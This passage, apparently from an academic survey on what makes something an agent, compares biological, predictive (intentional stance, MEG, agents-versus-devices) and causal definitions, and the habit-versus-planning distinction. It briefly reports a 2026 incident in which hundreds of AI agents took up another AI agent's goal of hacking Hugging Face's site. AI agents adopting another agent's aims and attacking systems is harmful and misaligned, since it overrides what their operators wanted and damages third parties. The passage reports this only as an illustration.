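Companies withdraw models that answer badly, so in one sense a chatbot's continued existence already depends on how well it does its job. But the company maintains the chatbot, much as a cat keeps her kitten warm, and could keep a bad model running for any reason it liked. A robot that has to find its charger comes closer to maintaining itself, because it stops if it fails. Unlike a starving bacterium, though, it doesn't fall apart, and somebody can recharge it a year later. This difference isn't absolute, since laboratories freeze bacteria and revive them after years, but a warm, active bacterium has to keep working to stay in one piece. On the biological account, therefore, present AI systems seem to have no goals of their own.

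Meincke (2018), in *Bio-agency and the possibility of artificial agents*, examines the claim that robots with bodies can never be agents because agency requires metabolism. She thinks this criticism brings out important differences between organisms and existing robots. But she rejects drawing conclusions about what agency could be from agency as we know it, because she finds no empirical or conceptual grounds for doing so.

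Meincke's objection is convincing against anyone who makes metabolism essential. If metabolism matters because it produces a system with something at stake, then anything else that produces such a system should be enough too. For example, engineers might build a robot whose parts wear out quickly, so that it has to gather material to rebuild them. If they also programmed it to survive, survival would be a goal they had assigned, but it would still matter for the robot itself. Barandiaran and colleagues could accept such a robot as an agent, because their definition refers to interdependent processes, not cells.

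### Functions from training

Another reply to the argument is that a system's goals come from its past. A heart has the function of pumping blood because hearts that did so helped earlier animals to survive and reproduce. Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* analyses agency using this idea from the philosophy of biology, that functions come from histories of selection or learning. On this view, a network that has learned to do something could have goals without having to keep itself alive.

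*Machine learning, functions and goals* defends engineers' common practice of calling only reinforcement learning systems agents. In supervised learning, a developer supplies inputs with the correct outputs, and the network learns to match them. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and receives a numerical reward. Both kinds of system learn to produce particular outputs in response to particular inputs, so both count as agents by the philosopher Fred Dretske's criteria. But reinforcement learning is sensitive to what an output is good for, because the system learns to exploit the effects of its outputs on its later inputs so that it does well over a whole episode.

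AlphaZero is a clear case. It may sacrifice a piece to reach a position ten moves later, and it learned to do so because such moves led to wins. The thermostat doesn't qualify, because it has learned nothing. A coding agent qualifies if its developers trained it by reinforcement on long tasks, where one command changes the situation for the next. The chatbot is in between. Most of its training is predicting the next piece of text, but developers usually then reward it for answers that people rate highly. Its outputs affect its later inputs within an answer, though much less than the coding agent's commands do.

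A critic can object that this only moves the assignment of goals to an earlier stage. As *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) points out, a task designer typically specifies the reward in advance to shape a particular behaviour. But shepherds similarly bred dogs for herding, and a sheepdog still has the goal of keeping the flock together, so a designer's choice of reward does not by itself show that a system lacks goals of its own.

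The account also has the odd consequence that two identical programs can differ in whether they have goals. Suppose a random number generator happened to produce a file identical to AlphaZero's trained network. A program using that file would play exactly the same chess, but it would have no goal of winning, because its network did not come from learning. Someone who thinks functions come from history can accept this, but the difference is irrelevant to predicting what a system will do next.

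More seriously, a function sets a standard of success, but success needn't matter for the thing that has the function. When a heart stops pumping, this is bad for the animal but not separately bad for the heart. Similarly, training explains why winning counts as success for AlphaZero, but once training has ended, nothing happens to AlphaZero if it loses. Butlin's proposal therefore explains well how a system can have a goal that its user didn't give it, but having such a goal doesn't give the system a stake in the result. Whether anything could matter to the system in a way that gives it moral status is a further issue.

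### Must an agent have goals of its own?

The remaining claim is that an agent must have some goals of its own. A clerk who posts letters for her employer acts when she posts them, even if she doesn't care whether they arrive. This shows that an agent can act on a goal that isn't her own. But the clerk also has her own goals, such as earning her wages, so the example doesn't show that something with no goals of its own can be an agent.

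Elena Popa rejected the claim for AI in 2021, arguing that human goals are part of what makes an AI system the kind of agent it is. Such a system may identify and pursue goals autonomously, but it relies on the human goals and values its designers built into it. She concludes that the system can't be morally responsible for what it does, and that we have to look at the people who design and deploy it.

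Popa's position fits the coding agent well and explains why we ask who gave it its task. It is less informative about goals that systems pick up from one another, since these may conflict with everything the designers wanted. She can still say that people's design choices made such goals possible, and her point about responsibility doesn't depend on whether the designers foresaw them. A defender of the biological account could accept all of this and still call the system she describes a sophisticated tool. The disagreement is then largely about which systems should be called agents, because both sides agree that the system steers towards a goal and has nothing of its own at stake.

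### Burge's primitive agency

The philosopher Tyler Burge also starts from living things, but he doesn't derive their goals from self-production. In work from 2009, he describes "primitive agency" as behaviour by a whole organism that is coordinated by the organism's central capacities and has a function for it. The organism doesn't have to represent anything. For example, a paramecium, which is a single-celled organism, swims by coordinating the beating of thousands of tiny hairs, so the swimming is something the whole organism does. Digestion is also useful to an animal, but it doesn't count as primitive agency because it is a process in the animal rather than something the whole animal does.

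The salmon is an easy case for Burge's account. Its swimming is a coordinated activity of the whole fish, and reproduction is an ordinary biological function, so it doesn't matter that the fish dies afterwards. Burge is also more definite about reflexes. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open how to classify useful behaviour from a mechanism that works independently of the rest of the organism. For Burge, a response that comes only from a part at the edge of the organism isn't the organism's action, however useful it is. But Burge takes biological functions for granted, while Barandiaran and colleagues try to explain why anything is good or bad for a bacterium at all.

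The bacterium also seems to be a primitive agent in Burge's sense, since it swims forward only when its flagella turn together in a bundle. The thermostat has no function for itself and hardly anything to coordinate. Burge's account is about organisms, so it doesn't cover the coding agent. But someone who accepts training as a source of functions could borrow his distinction between what the whole does and what its parts do. When the coding agent reads an error message, changes its plan and edits a different file, the whole loop produces the behaviour, whereas a spelling checker that runs whenever the agent saves a file works more like a reflex.

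## Definitions by prediction and by causal structure

The biological account makes agency depend on what a system has at stake. Daniel Dennett made it depend on how well we can predict the system by treating it as an agent. This idea applies to machines as easily as to bacteria, and computer scientists have since turned it into formulas. Some now prefer a causal test, in which an experimenter changes the effects of a system's actions and checks whether the system starts to act differently.

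### The intentional stance

In 1971 Dennett described three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, we calculate it from the state of the circuits and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that the program works as its author intended and work through its instructions. From the intentional stance, we ask what move a player would make if they knew the rules and the position and wanted to win. The first two methods are too slow to be practical against a good program, so a human opponent uses the third.

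An observer takes the intentional stance by working out what the system ought to believe, given what it can perceive, and what it ought to want. She then predicts that it will do whatever is rational given those beliefs and desires. She can make this prediction without first finding a belief inside the system.

This seems to make agents a product of our ignorance, since a being that could track every particle would not need to attribute beliefs and desires to anyone to predict their behaviour. Dennett replied by imagining Martians who could do this watching a stockbroker order shares. They can predict every movement of his fingers, but they miss that he could have placed the same order on another telephone or in other words, and that the market would have reacted in the same way. To see what these possibilities have in common, they would have to treat him as someone who wants to buy shares.

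Dennett generalised this in "Real Patterns" (1991), arguing that a pattern in some data is real if the data can be described more briefly than by listing it item by item. A row of a thousand alternating black and white squares has such a description. So does the same row with a few squares smudged, if we accept some errors or list them separately. Beliefs and goals are real patterns in behaviour in this sense, whether or not anyone notices them. But Dennett also allowed that two observers might ascribe different beliefs to the same person and predict her equally well overall, while making different mistakes. In that case, he thought there need be no further fact about which observer was right.

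Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, considers the objection that software has no goals and only its operator does. He thinks this is right for calculators and compilers, but finds the intentional stance increasingly useful for AI agents. When an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. He also cites an attack that nobody could have predicted from what the operators wanted, in which hundreds of AI agents adopted another AI agent's goal of hacking the site of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

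### Agent or device?

"Useful for prediction" is vague, because almost any description predicts something. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, make it precise by setting two kinds of explanation against each other. A device hypothesis is a rule that maps inputs to outputs. An agent hypothesis names a function that the system is trying to optimise and assumes that it usually picks the best action. If the observer starts out thinking the two kinds equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

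P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the probability that the agent hypotheses, averaged together, gave to the observed behaviour, and M_d is the same for the device hypotheses.

Suppose something takes ten steps, all towards a lamp. One hypothesis is that it wants to reach the lamp, which gives each step a probability of 0.9. The other is that it moves at random, which gives each step 0.5. The ratio is (0.9/0.5)¹⁰, or about 357 to 1, so if the two hypotheses were equally likely at the start, the probability that it is an agent is now about 99.7%. If one of the ten steps had gone the other way, the ratio would have been about 40 to 1. But the observer might also have considered a device that nearly always steps to the right, where the lamp happens to be. That hypothesis predicts the ten steps just as well as the goal does, so the steps give no reason to prefer one over the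 other. Whether the observer concludes that the thing is an agent therefore depends heavily on which devices the observer thinks of.

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In this test, a device chooses a direction based on its last move and what is in the cell ahead, which allows more than 100 trillion different rules. An agent's goal is to reach one of the balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. They were nearly 100,000 to 1 when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, even though it could have done so in 36. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the clumsy route. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to 1 in favour of a device.

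In another run, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. Modelling the triangle as an agent with a single fixed goal predicted this worse than modelling it as a device, but modelling it as an agent that could change goals predicted it far better than either. So the method can handle someone who takes up the violin and gives up after a week, a case that was difficult for definitions based on persistence.

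Some of the results depend on the choice of hypotheses. The method classified a triangle that followed the walls as a device. Orseau and colleagues may be right that the temptation to say it "wants to avoid walls" fades once we have the simple rule, but the experiment never tested that goal, because the only goals they gave their agents were balloons. The method also classified a triangle that moved at random for 100 steps as a device, with 92% probability, although neither kind of hypothesis predicted its movement well. Those two classifications are the only ones available, even when neither describes the system.

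### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett, but they replace the verdict with a score. They ask how well the hypothesis that a system is pursuing a given goal predicts what it does, compared with guessing at random. With slightly simplified notation, their maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is

MEG_U(π) = max_q E_π [ Σ_D ( log q(D | o_D) − log(1/n_D) ) ]

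Here π is the system's policy, which gives the probability of each action after each observation. The utility function U represents the proposed goal by assigning a number to each outcome. The sum runs over the system's decisions D, o_D is what the system observes before a decision, n_D is the number of options it has, and E_π averages over what it actually does. The predictions come from a set of model policies q, which contains the most random policy for each level of success at U that a policy could achieve. This avoids assuming anything about the system except how well it does at U, and it lets a system count as an agent even if it pursues its goal incompetently.

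MacDermott and colleagues use the example of a mouse that sees a piece of cheese on its left or its right and goes one way or the other. Let U be +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The model policies then go towards the cheese with probability

e^β / (e^β + e^(−β))

where β measures how reliably the mouse pursues it. If β is 0 the model tosses a coin, and if β is very large it almost never misses. Suppose the real mouse goes towards the cheese 90% of the time. The best model does the same, with β equal to ln 3, and the score is

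0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + ln 2 ≈ 0.37

in nats, units of information based on natural logarithms. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, one that chooses at random scores 0, and one that never misses scores ln 2, or 0.69, which is the maximum for a choice between two options.

Over ten such choices, the 90% mouse's expected total is about 3.7, and e^3.7 is about 40, which matches the odds for the thing that took nine steps out of ten towards the lamp. MEG therefore measures the same sort of evidence as Bayes' rule did in that example, except that the rival hypothesis is always random choice and never a clever device.

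A mouse that runs away from the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.37, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that the score measures how unlikely it is that the system's performance is an accident, and consistently missing the cheese is no accident either. They mention that one could give such policies a negative score, but for simplicity they don't. Economists treat two utility functions as equivalent when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, whereas MEG also allows negative multiples. A program that always protects a user's files and one that always deletes them therefore get the same score for the goal of keeping the files, so anyone using MEG to check a system's safety also has to check whether the system is pursuing the goal or working against it.

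When a system's goal is unknown, MEG can search a class of utility functions and take the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG both with a specified goal and with this search, on a small grid where the system has to walk past a cliff to a goal while the wind sometimes blows it a square too far. With the goal specified, the score of the best policy for reaching it fell from 37.8 to 16.8 as they enlarged the goal from one square to three, because success became easier and was therefore weaker evidence of trying. The score rose slightly, to 18.9, with four squares. When they used the search instead, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The policy always headed for the nearest part of the goal area, so a narrower goal explained its behaviour better than the one it was optimising.

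MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's choices affect an outcome only through an intermediate variable, its goal-directedness score for that variable is at least as high as its score for the outcome. A chess engine's moves affect the result only through the positions they lead to, so its score for reaching certain positions can't be lower than its score for winning. An observer can therefore find evidence of a long-term goal without waiting for the outcome, but a high score doesn't show whether the system pursues something for its own sake or as a means to something else.

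### Changing what actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) give a causal meaning to Dennett's phrase that agents are "moved by reasons". They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A company that sets its price to maximise profit would change it if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

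They worry that a comparison of predictions could mistake the rock for an agent, because it considers only what a system does and the rock does block the water perfectly. The comparison probably wouldn't make this mistake with the rock, since "it stays where it is" is a very short description of it as a device. But the worry is justified for complicated accidents, such as a copy of AlphaZero's network that a random number generator happened to produce.

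Their test also uses a mouse. It starts on the middle one of three squares and chooses left or right. There is ice on the ground, so it slips and goes the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.3. So a mouse that wants the cheese goes right, but so does a mouse that simply likes going right.

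To distinguish them, the experimenter puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time for many rounds, so that the mouse can learn about the change. Choosing left now gives a 70% chance of getting the cheese. Alternatively, she leaves the cheese where it was and changes the ice so that the mouse slips three quarters of the time, which also makes left the better choice. A mouse that wants cheese switches to left in both cases.

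She then checks whether the mouse switches because of what its choice brings about. She moves the cheese again, but this time puts the mouse on a random square whatever it chooses. A mouse that was choosing in order to get the cheese now has no reason to change its habits, so if it does change them, it may just be turning towards the smell. Finally, she can find out what the mouse wants as an end by giving it the cheese half the time, wherever it stands. If it then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese. MEG can't distinguish means from ends in this way.

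A negative result is less informative, because even a perfectly rational mouse wouldn't switch sides if the probability of cheese on the right fell from 0.9 to 0.8. Right would still be the better choice. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies every agent correctly and adds no false ones, but they assume that agents always choose optimally, know about every change, and break ties in a fixed way. Real animals and programs don't meet these conditions, so in practice the procedure only provides evidence about whether something is an agent.

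MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the causal definition, object that the definition depends on how someone draws the model. The procedure distinguishes ordinary variables, such as where the cheese is today, from mechanisms, such as how often it is on the right. If a modeller describes the same mouse without any mechanisms, the procedure finds no agent. Kenton and colleagues make the distinction more concrete by assuming repeated rounds and defining a mechanism as whatever stays fixed long enough for the mouse to learn about it. This works in a laboratory, but it is less clear what counts as a round for a system that does a job only once.

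### The thermostat and the chess engine

According to Orseau and colleagues, Dennett regards the thermostat as the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. It is a borderline case under their test because two short descriptions both predict its behaviour well: "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" describes it as a device, and "keep the temperature close to the setting" describes it as an agent.

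The chess engine is clearly an agent on their approach. They discuss a close relative, the network in DeepMind's AlphaGo that proposes Go moves, which plays at a high level even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this network would be a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" takes only a few words. However, those words predict a particular move only if the observer can work out which moves win, which is easy on a grid with four balloons and impossible in chess. A club player facing AlphaZero can be almost certain that it will win without having any idea how, so the intentional stance predicts the result of the game better than the individual moves.

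MEG gives the thermostat the highest possible score for a choice between two options. In ordinary weather, either "on" or "off" moves the temperature towards the setting, and the thermostat always picks the one that does, so it scores ln 2, or 0.69, per decision, the same as a mouse that never misses the cheese. The chess engine usually has about 30 legal moves and could score up to ln 30, or 3.4, per move, though it scores less when several moves are equally good. This difference comes only from the number of options, so a heating system with 30 power levels that always chose the single best one would score as high as a perfect chess player.

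On the causal definition, the thermostat by itself isn't an agent. Kenton and colleagues imagine that somebody changes the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder, as Levine also points out. But if the designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. The training process is an agent because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy generally isn't, because it no longer changes.

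By this standard, AlphaZero's network alone isn't an agent, whereas Orseau and colleagues would class such a network as a clear case of one. The whole engine is harder to classify because it can adapt in part. If programmers let pawns move backwards and add this rule to the part of the engine that searches possible continuations, the engine will immediately find some good backward moves. Its network, however, will still evaluate positions as if the ordinary rules applied. Which verdict is more useful depends on the situations the system will face. Under the usual rules, assuming that the engine has the goal of winning predicts its play very well, whether or not it could adapt. Its ability to adapt matters a great deal when predicting what it will do in an unfamiliar situation.

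The coding agent does better on the causal test than a typical trained policy, even though its model doesn't change while it works. If an engineer secretly makes the copy command delete files instead, the agent notices that a file is missing, investigates, and probably copies the next one another way. The objection that only its input has changed, and not its policy, could also be made about humans, since we learn about such changes through our senses. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because we adapt when told what has changed.

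The same reasoning applies to the bacterium as to the thermostat. If an experimenter rewired its motors so that it tumbled when it should run, it would drift away from the sugar and would not learn to correct this. Over many generations, though, mutants that swam the right way would take over. The bacterium therefore counts as an agent only when taken together with the evolution that produced it. This would surprise anyone who accepts the biological account, on which the bacterium is an agent and the thermostat isn't.

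### Does everything maximise something?

Any behaviour maximises some utility function, because we can define one that assigns 1 to exactly what the system does and 0 to everything else. A marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl, for example, maximises the function that assigns 1 to rolling exactly that way. So if acting as though one had a utility function is enough for agency, everything is an agent.

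John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences between gambles satisfy four conditions, she chooses as if she were maximising the average of some utility function. One condition forbids preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Levine explains that a person with such preferences will pay for each trade until she is back where she started, with less money. The theorem excludes these preferences, but it doesn't restrict how finely we describe the outcomes. If "having A after giving up C" counts as a different outcome from "having A", her preferences are no longer circular, and she is just paying for outcomes she prefers.

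MacDermott and colleagues reply that the goal should concern something other than the system's own actions. They accept that any policy without randomness gets the highest possible score if the goal can be to do exactly what it does, and they warn that measuring a language model by the text it produces would therefore reveal little. If the goal has to concern the effects of actions, the score is informative, because many different actions can lead to the same effect. This requirement deals well with the made-up utility functions, but it doesn't exclude the marble. If a modeller treats "left" and "right" as options for the marble, it always picks the one that brings it nearer the bottom and scores 0.69, like the thermostat. The modeller can avoid this by giving the marble only one option at each point, but that assumes in advance that the marble isn't choosing.

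Another reply is to prefer short descriptions. The made-up utility function is as long as a complete record of the behaviour, so it explains nothing, while "it wants to win" is short. Orseau and colleagues develop this by giving each hypothesis a starting probability of 2^(−L), where L is the length of the shortest program for it in some programming language. However, they point out that a device hypothesis can include a general planning program together with a goal, so it can make the same predictions as any agent hypothesis while being longer only by the fixed length of the planner. The odds in favour of an agent therefore have an upper limit, however long we watch, and that limit depends on the planner's length in the chosen language. The limit would be very low in a language with a built-in planning command.

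They also suggest penalising hypotheses that take a long time to compute, so that a device hypothesis containing a planner is penalised for the time its planning takes. But planning in the agent hypotheses isn't penalised, so everything may start to look like an agent. To compensate, they propose doubling the penalty for complicated goals. These adjustments are sensible, but no fact about the system determines how large they should be.

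The causal definition does best against this objection. A utility function that rewards the marble for rolling as it does doesn't predict what the marble would do if rolling left had different consequences. The marble would roll the same way, so it fails the test. Ernest Nagel wanted a behavioural test that excluded the marble, and the causal definition provides one if behaviour includes what a system would do after an experimenter intervened. But Nagel also wanted to include the thermostat, which the causal definition excludes unless we count its designers.

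### Is the agent in the eye of the beholder?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Some of its examples target MEG. In one, a mouse is in a grid with no cheese, so wandering at random looks the same as pursuing cheese. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

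MEG gives both mice a score of zero because neither can affect the supposed goal. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is also the highest score available to the mouse without cheese, so every way of behaving is equally directed at cheese. That is true, but only because none of them is directed at cheese at all. Rajcic and Søgaard also think the answer in the black hole case may depend on how we formalise it. But if the goal is just to end up in the hole, every policy succeeds equally, so the only model policy left is the random one and the score must be zero.

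The case without cheese reveals a weakness. A mouse that carefully searches every corner of the empty grid also scores zero, although it is plainly looking for something. Scheffler raised the same problem in 1959 with the example of a cat at an empty mousehole. MacDermott and colleagues can reply that MEG measures evidence of goal-directedness, that a lack of evidence doesn't show that there is no goal, and that an observer can get evidence by adding cheese to the grid.

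A more general difficulty is that a goal can always be made more specific. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, whether cream cheese would do, and whether it wants to eat the cheese or only to stop others from eating it. Experiments can answer each of these questions, much as lamps can show whether plankton follow the light, but there is always another question to ask. Behaviour also depends on what the agent believes. Levine describes a delivery drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map labels the highway as the destination. An observer who sees only the flight can't tell whether the drone has a bad map or a bad goal. Levine notes that without further assumptions, nobody can recover both an agent's goal and its model of the world from its behaviour, even in principle.

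Rajcic and Søgaard also put two mice in the grid. If the first sees the second walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the second is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the second may be reasoning about the first in turn. The calculations needed to model this grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This seriously limits our ability to measure systems that interact, as AI agents increasingly do. But a quantity can be objective and still too hard to calculate, and Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it doesn't exist.

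A system's goals may also be hard to identify by looking inside it. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can realise the same goal in so many ways that the weights don't reveal it. This is weak evidence about goals, because a network that sorts points into two groups doesn't pursue anything. They acknowledge that the type of program they used may partly explain the result. They also argue that an agent's goal needn't be fully inside it. For example, a mouse might learn to find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese.

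Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, avoid the search by building systems in which beliefs and preferences are separate quantities that an engineer can read. They count a system as an agent if its actions follow rationally from its beliefs and preferences, and an observer can trace each action back to the ones that caused it. This is close to the standard theory of action, and it removes the guesswork for systems built this way. Most current AI systems, including the model inside the coding agent, have no parts labelled as beliefs or preferences.

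Rajcic and Søgaard's strongest conclusion is that a score describes the relation between a system and the framework used to model it, not an underlying property of the system. They accept that such measures can still be practical tools if researchers state their assumptions. They suggest putting AI systems in realistic simulations with other agents and observing when persistent behaviour emerges, without first ascribing goals to them.

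In *Agency is Frame-Dependent* (2025), David Abel and colleagues defend a related but less sceptical claim. They argue that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a frame of reference, which includes choices such as where the system ends and its environment begins. To support this, they argue that properties biological accounts treat as essential to agency, such as individuality and having norms, each depend on the frame.

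Agency can depend on a frame without being a matter of opinion. A passenger walking down a train has different speeds relative to the train and the platform, but everyone who measures correctly from the platform will get the same answer. Similarly, everyone who draws the boundary around the thermostat alone should agree that it fails the causal test, and everyone who includes its designers should agree that the combination passes. Orseau and colleagues make agency depend on more than the frame, since their probability that a system is an agent also reflects the observer's background knowledge and how much she can compute. Two people can therefore watch the same engine play the same game and correctly arrive at different probabilities.

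The comparison with speed is limited because physicists can convert a speed measured from the train into one measured from the platform, but nobody has a similar rule for agency. Knowing whether the thermostat alone is an agent doesn't settle whether the thermostat with its designers is one, so we have to run the test again. Some frames also suit a purpose better than others. A homeowner wondering why the bedroom keeps getting colder needs to know that the thermostat won't adjust to a wrongly wired heater. A manufacturer planning next year's model is interested in the system that includes the designers, because they will notice the fault.

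## Planning, learning and internal models

Researchers can compute a goal-directedness score or run the causal test without looking inside a system. Some philosophers think this leaves out something essential, because two systems can behave identically for very different reasons. In the best-known example, from 1981, Ned Block described a machine that talks sensibly although nothing inside it resembles thinking.

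### A machine that looks everything up

Alan Turing proposed testing a machine's intelligence by whether a judge exchanging typed messages with it could tell it from a person. Block imagined programmers writing down every possible conversation of a certain length in which one side's replies are all sensible. After each message from the judge, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins exactly like the present one and prints the next line. This machine would pass the test, but it only searches a list, and Block concluded that the only intelligence involved is the programmers'.

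The same construction works for action. Russell and Norvig's agent function gives one action for every history of inputs, and one could in principle write it out as a table. Suppose such a table controls a kitchen robot that makes an omelette and fetches another egg if it drops one. The robot never predicts what will happen if it fetches an egg, but its behaviour is still plastic and persistent. It gets the same MEG score as a robot that does the same things by planning, because the score depends only on the policy.

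Nobody could build this robot or Block's machine. With 30 symbols there are about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ possible texts of a thousand characters, and the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block only needed his machine to be conceivable. If a lookup table could behave this way, planning must be more than behaving this way. But the table's size matters when we judge real systems. A system that copes with a huge range of situations its makers never foresaw can't have a stored answer for each, so it must be working something out. Its behaviour is therefore good evidence of some inner organisation, but doesn't show which kind.

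The robot with the table might still be an agent. Someone who defines agency by behaviour can accept it as one because it produces an omelette despite all sorts of mishaps. But she can't explain its trip to the fridge by saying that it expects an egg to lead to an omelette. On the standard theory of action, the trip is an action only if it has that kind of explanation.

### Levers and habits

Psychologists can test whether an animal acts on an expectation of this kind. Suppose a rat has learned to press lever A for food and lever B for water. Food is worth 10 to the rat and water is worth 6, so it usually presses A. An experimenter takes the rat out of the box, lets it eat some of the food and then makes it ill, after which the food is worth nothing to it. She then puts the rat back in front of the levers and observes which one it presses.

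If the rat has stored only a value for each action, it has the numbers

Q(A) = 10, Q(B) = 6

and its illness hasn't changed them, because it wasn't pressing anything when it fell ill. It presses A. But the rat may instead have stored what each lever delivers and, separately, what each outcome is worth. It can then calculate the value of pressing a lever as

V(lever) = Σ P(outcome | lever) × U(outcome)

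where P is the probability of an outcome and U is its worth. If the levers always work, V(A) is now 1 × 0 = 0 and V(B) is 1 × 6 = 6, so the rat switches to B at once.

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung calls the first arrangement habitual control and the second goal-directed control. Goal-directed control is narrower than goal-directed behaviour. A rat that presses lever A out of habit still behaves in a goal-directed way, since it will reach the lever from any corner of the box and walk round an obstacle to get there.

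Experimenters disconnect the levers during the test, because a habit would also adapt if pressing delivered the worthless food, only more slowly. Suppose that after each press the rat moves the stored value a tenth of the way towards the value of what it has just received. Q(A) then falls from 10 to 9, 8.1, 7.3, 6.6 and 5.9, and after five presses the rat prefers B. Pressing also fades when no food comes, so experimenters compare these rats with others whose food is still good.

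Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson ran an experiment of this type in 1981. Their rats pressed a lever less often for food that had since made them ill, which suggests that rats can exercise goal-directed control. Adams later found that rats trained for much longer kept pressing as before. The same animal can therefore act in either way, depending partly on how practised the action is. Chai and Railton suggest that an agent might not calculate everything because fixed responses demand less cognition and work well in recurring situations.

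Computer scientists draw much the same distinction in reinforcement learning. A model-free learner stores how well each action has tended to turn out. A model-based learner also learns the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after each action, and uses it to choose actions. According to Dung, habitual and goal-directed control correspond to particular forms of these two methods.

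A system can pass the devaluation test with less than a full model. Suppose lever A opens a door to a room with food in it. A system that has stored only "A ends in food" will stop pressing A when the food loses its value. But if it sees somebody lock the food in a cupboard, it will keep pressing A until it has failed a few times. A system that has stored each step can work out immediately that pressing A is now pointless. Devaluation therefore tests whether a system responds to what an outcome is worth. Planning also requires it to respond to what its actions bring about, and the experiments that Kenton and colleagues describe, with ice and moving cheese, test for that.

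The thermostat fails the devaluation test, because it goes on heating a house when nobody needs the warmth. The bacterium seems to fail it too. Julius Adler reported in 1969 that *E. coli* mutants that could no longer use the sugar galactose still swam towards it. AlphaZero would give a mixed result, as it did on the causal test. If programmers made a draw worth as much as a win, its search would adjust at once, but its network wouldn't until they retrained it. A lookup table would pass if somebody had written "press B" next to every history in which the food made the rat ill, so passing the test doesn't prove that a system plans, though the test can still expose a habit.

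### Does a planner act for reasons?

In 2023 Butlin argued that model-based reinforcement learners act for reasons. As Dung presents it, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A model-based learner represents which states follow from its actions and how valuable those states are.
2. Given its goals, these are facts that count in favour of some actions.
3. The learner chooses its actions on the basis of these representations.
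4. To act on the basis of representing facts that count in favour of an action is to act for a reason.
5. So model-based learners act for reasons.

The argument fits Davidson's early theory quite closely. The learner's transition function plays the role of a belief about what an action will lead to, and the value the learner assigns to the result plays the role of a favourable attitude. Together they cause the action that they support.

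Dung objects that Butlin has described only goal-directed control. Dung thinks the fourth premise is too weak because a person's reasons belong to the person, but much of the calculation in her brain doesn't belong to her. When she reaches for a cup, for example, her motor system may predict where various movements would take her hand and select one. She isn't aware of these predictions and can't reflect on them, so it would be odd to call them her reasons for moving her elbow.

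Dung therefore sets a higher standard for acting for reasons. A system must have beliefs, which he takes to be structured states that it can combine with one another and with different desires, and revise in light of new evidence. He thinks some model-based learners might meet this condition already or soon. The system must also be able to consider its reasons as reasons and endorse or reject them. Dung proposes that the two conditions are sufficient together, but he leaves open whether they are necessary.

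The motor system example shows that the fourth premise needs a restriction, but a weaker one than Dung's would be enough to exclude the motor system. The predictions that guide an elbow serve only part of what a person is doing, whereas a rat's expectation of water guides what the rat as a whole does. If we require that the representations control the behaviour of the whole system, as in Burge's account of primitive agency, the rat and the model-based learner can both qualify without reflecting on anything. O'Brien's cat still acts when she retreats from the dog, even though she doesn't see the dog as a reason to retreat. It seems better to say that Butlin has identified a simple form of acting for reasons and Dung a richer one, which includes the ability to defend what one does.

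Both exclude the kitchen robot with the table. Following Butlin, Dung holds that behaviour that fits means to ends contributes to agency only if the system learned the connection between them, and the robot has learned nothing.

### What a general agent must contain

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that a robot could behave intelligently by reacting to its surroundings without representing them. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that this approach has a limit. If a system can achieve a wide enough range of goals, anyone with access to its policy can use it to reconstruct how the environment works.

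They assume an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The probability of moving from one state to another after a given action stays constant, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the complete state. Its policy takes the history so far and a goal, and returns one action, without randomness.

The goals are chains of up to n sub-goals, which the agent must reach in order, or choices between such chains. For instance, a maintenance robot may have to repair a machine step by step, or else find an engineer and alert her. The theorem applies to an agent that satisfies

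P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds)

for every goal up to that length. The number δ is its maximum failure rate relative to the best agent. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent works or whether its preferences are consistent.

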